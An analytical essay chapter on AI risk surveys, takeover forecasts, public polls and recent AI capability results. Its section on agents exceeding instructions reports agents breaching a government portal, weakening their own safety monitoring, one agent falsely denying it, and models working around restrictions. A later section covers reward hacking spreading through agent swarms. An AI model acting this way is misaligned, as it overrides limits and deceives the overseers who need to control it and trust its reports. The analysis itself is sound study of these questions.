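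*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey in the series, conducted in 2016. The median probability researchers gave was 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one. Seven years later, the median for an extremely good outcome had halved to 10 per cent, while the other was unchanged.

The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the question gave the cause as future AI advances, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. When it gave the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 19.4 per cent. But the second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances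 could cause this outcome. Different respondents answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question came with the odds of other unlikely events.

Survey results depend on who takes part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many others did the same, the results overstate how worried researchers are. AI Impacts kept its survey invitation vague to avoid this. It also found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely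 to respond but had about the same opinions as everyone else. This suggests that their lower response rate didn't skew the results much, but it doesn't show whether losing people who disliked the questions did.

One result in the paper by Grace and colleagues should be ignored because it contradicts another. They report that 71 per cent of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance, but elsewhere they put the same group's median for that outcome at 5 per cent.

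### What later surveys add

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its methods *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". Other recent surveys mostly use different questions, so their results don't directly update the table.

The largest survey is by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the invitations. Their stated response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the survey. They asked what one thing about AI worried people most, and deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use, 10 per cent for misuse and 9 per cent for misinformation. In answer to another question, 87 per cent said that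 AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology instead of a potential superintelligence. The answers to their question can't quite show this, since somebody who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and almost as many named the concentration of power, either of which could lead to an existential catastrophe. The paper also cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. That fits the mixed answers that AI Impacts received.

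Some surveys use alarming words for relatively modest events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Single hurricanes have caused that much damage. Over three rounds of questions, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual.

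The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts called LEAP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median member expects AI to have an effect by 2040 comparable to a "technology of the century". According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented another of the panel's results, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had asked members what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

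Audiences who choose to hear about AI risk give much higher estimates than researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees at a Harvard event using a close variant of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' average.

AI researchers may be growing more cautious. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Some of the difference may come from the surveys' samples and wording.

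AI has already progressed faster than some of the forecasts predicted. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need about 27 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025, a quarter of the LEAP panel gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. In November 2026, AI systems wrote proofs that settled a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open for more than forty years. The typical 2023 forecast now looks decades too late, although the comparison isn't exact, because this was not a Millennium Prize problem and the 2023 question was about an AI working without human help.

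This is a good reason to distrust the dates researchers predict, but a weaker reason to distrust their views on whether the outcome will be good. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but it also brings the benefits sooner.

### Individual forecasts and public opinion

The most widely reported forecast of late 2026 is Christiano's. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his longer-term figure, which assumes that companies take no proactive steps.

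These numbers are consistent only if the risk grows or the precautions matter a great deal. A steady risk of 10 per cent a year compounds to about 27 per cent over three years, and reaching 50 per cent would require about 21 per cent a year.

Christiano also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, that implies roughly a 30 per cent chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives within that year. His reasons include hundreds of mathematical results that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. These results are evidence about what AI can do, which is a separate question from whether people could control it. Patel reports that Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

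CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a similarly stark forecast from inside the industry, made by a senior researcher at Anthropic about the next decade. In reply, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support such numbers and that they lend false authority to a guess. People who have to decide whether to build a dangerous technology must still judge how dangerous it is, even though there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, and a rough number at least makes their judgement clear enough to dispute. The number also has to be quoted accurately. Shendruk's article at one point changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which would more than double the yearly risk.

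In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His forecast is about capability, and could be right whether the result is a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but that there is a real risk that its abilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The statement gives no probability for either outcome. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They know more than outsiders about their companies' work, but they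 also have careers and money invested in AI being important.

In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). In another poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances and wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

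These polls measure how concerned people are, which doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks there is a one in 100 chance that AI will kill everybody has every reason to be very concerned. The polls are more useful as evidence about politics. They lend some support to Jedlička's view that people would resist a gradual loss of control, although telling a pollster about a worry takes much less effort than resisting.

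### Why the figures don't measure the fate of the endowment

AI Impacts gives rapid growth in human flourishing as its example of an extremely good outcome. A researcher who expects AI to cure most diseases and end poverty might well choose that description, and so might one who expects AI to help humanity settle a billion galaxies. Yet by Newberry's figures, the second future could contain more than a billion billion times as many lives as the first.

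Expected value depends heavily on how many of the futures that survey respondents called extremely good would use the endowment well. Suppose a future that does so is worth 100 and any other is worth almost nothing. If every future they called extremely good used the endowment well, their mean answer of 23 per cent would give an expected value of 23. If only one in a thousand did, the expected value would be 0.023, and the survey is equally consistent with both cases.

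Forecasts of bad outcomes are just as hard to convert into estimates of what would happen to the cosmic endowment. Extinction caused by AI might leave the galaxies empty, full of factories or full of happy machines. Severe disempowerment could mean misery, or a comfortable life on a small share of the resources. A forecast of AI takeover covers who would be in charge, but not how they would use the endowment.

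Hardly any of these surveys include a question about how long an outcome would last. Christiano, however, warned in September 2026 of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. This judgement is based on the kind of argument about lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues make, so it isn't independent evidence for that argument.

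AI Impacts asked people to assume that human-level AI would exist. It did not ask how good the future would be without such AI, or how the danger from AI compared with that from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. So the answers can't show whether AI changes humanity's prospects more than any other event.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The behaviour of present systems is more direct evidence about control. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the best-known incident, an agent breached an Australian government portal for health-insurance data in June, and the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI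 crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Two later cases concerned oversight. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

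Anthropic described similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

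These cases are better evidence about advanced AI than the agent that put a bucket over its head. They involve recent, capable systems acting in the real world, and many of the agents treated a rule as an obstacle to finishing a task, which is a mild form of the behaviour that the argument about power-seeking predicts. These cases also weaken the reassurance that Thorstad drew from a chatbot's refusal to harm people, since a model can reject a terrible proposal in conversation and still ignore a smaller restriction during a task.

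These cases are still far from a takeover. No agent gained lasting power, and the companies were able to investigate and respond. An agent that ignores a website's restrictions might still refuse to hurt anyone. In the 2023 survey, 82 per cent of researchers thought it likely that some advanced systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Seeking power was the only one of eleven traits for which the median answer fell below even odds. The 2026 incidents mostly match the expectation about unexpected methods, seventeen years before the date in the question, but they don't settle whether AI systems will seek power.

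The number of cases is also hard to interpret. Nineteen incidents would be alarming in a thousand tasks, but would suggest that agents almost always behave if there were a billion. The count rises when companies use more agents or search their records more carefully, and it leaves out unnoticed incidents. The delays in Australia and Philadelphia show that even serious mistakes can go unreported for months.

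### Cheating that spreads

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because researchers choose the conditions and count every result. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) describes 17 experiments that Sumer Vaid ran with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plan before collecting any data so that nobody could choose the most striking analysis afterwards. Reward hacking is a form of cheating in which a system gets credit for a task without doing it as intended.

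Some agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94 per cent of them cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

An agent that passes a test on its own may therefore behave differently in a group. This matters for any plan to use AI to supervise AI, and for the proposal to protect an institution's values by having many copies of a mind vote. Such a vote works only if the copies fail independently, which they do not if they pick up cheating from one another.

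Vaid's results don't show that the agents had any goal beyond a good score. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's worry that training rewards high scores over helping people, and that models are learning to exploit this. Vaid's experiments make that worry more credible. But cheating on a task is very different from planning to take over, and better grading might reduce the cheating. Christiano expects such improvements to help for the next few generations of models but doubts they would be enough for a superintelligence.

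### Proofs, secure software and diagnosis

The strongest evidence of what AI might contribute comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square grid of figures. The determinant is quick to compute. The permanent adds all the products used in the determinant instead of subtracting half of them, and the proofs show that no method based on addition and multiplication can compute it efficiently for large grids. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check, as Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

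Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The three people who wrote the paper said that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they verified, simplified and clarified them. A day after the first VP ≠ VNP proof, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how fast the work needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Many experts had expected a different answer, so the AI did more than fill in the details of what people already believed.

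These results show that AI can make discoveries that experts had tried and failed to make for decades. They make it more plausible that AI could one day solve the scientific problems involved in settling space or ending disease. But a proof is unusually easy to check, and an AI can try thousands of ideas that fail with little harm done. We can't test a new form of government, or a spacecraft meant to work for a billion years, in this way.

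Christiano treats the same mathematical results as a reason for alarm, because he sees them as a reason to expect superintelligence soon. Greater capability raises both the possible gain and the possible loss, and a proof is no evidence of whether the AI that wrote it would obey people if it were more powerful.

Research on secure software is closer to the problem of control. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. Such proofs used to take experts years, and verifying the core of one operating system took 20 person-years. Proofs that need less expert time could make it much harder to steal AI models or attack power grids, which would help guard against several of the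 routes to catastrophe.

Each proof covers only the properties specified for it. One rules out memory errors in certain test programs for inputs up to a set size, but it doesn't prove that the software is useful or that nobody will misuse it. The method can't yet show that an AI is aligned, because nobody knows how to write "does what people would want" as a precise mathematical property. AI that can analyse software also helps attackers. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song warned that AI agents can already find and exploit real vulnerabilities.

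Medicine offers evidence that AI can benefit people now alive. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which an AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

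That is a large difference, and better diagnosis could save many lives. But results from simulated patients don't show whether real patients would recover, which also depends on treatment, cost and whether people follow advice. Better diagnosis also can't cure diseases that have no treatment, so it is even further from the medicine in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, which would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

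### Why a few years of evidence can't show permanence

We could learn little about how an AI system would behave over millions of years from even a perfect record of good behaviour. If an AI-run institution operated for ten years without failing, we could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk of failure above about 26 per cent. To show from its record alone that the yearly risk was below one in a million, we would have to observe it for about three million years without a failure.

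When engineers can't observe one system for long enough, they usually test many copies at once. Observing three million systems for one year would provide as much evidence as observing one for three million years, if each failed independently and none became less reliable with age. Vaid's experiments cast doubt on whether failures would be independent, and nobody has been able to test the effect of age over more than a few years. An institution that lasted for millions of years would also face situations that its test copies had never encountered.

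The same problem affects evidence about scale. None of these studies involved a machine that copied itself from raw materials or built an industry without people, as Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would have to do. A system that can prove a famous theorem may be able to design such a probe. But people can only use physics and engineering arguments to judge whether the probe would still work and serve its original purpose after a journey of a billion years, because they can't wait that long for a test result.
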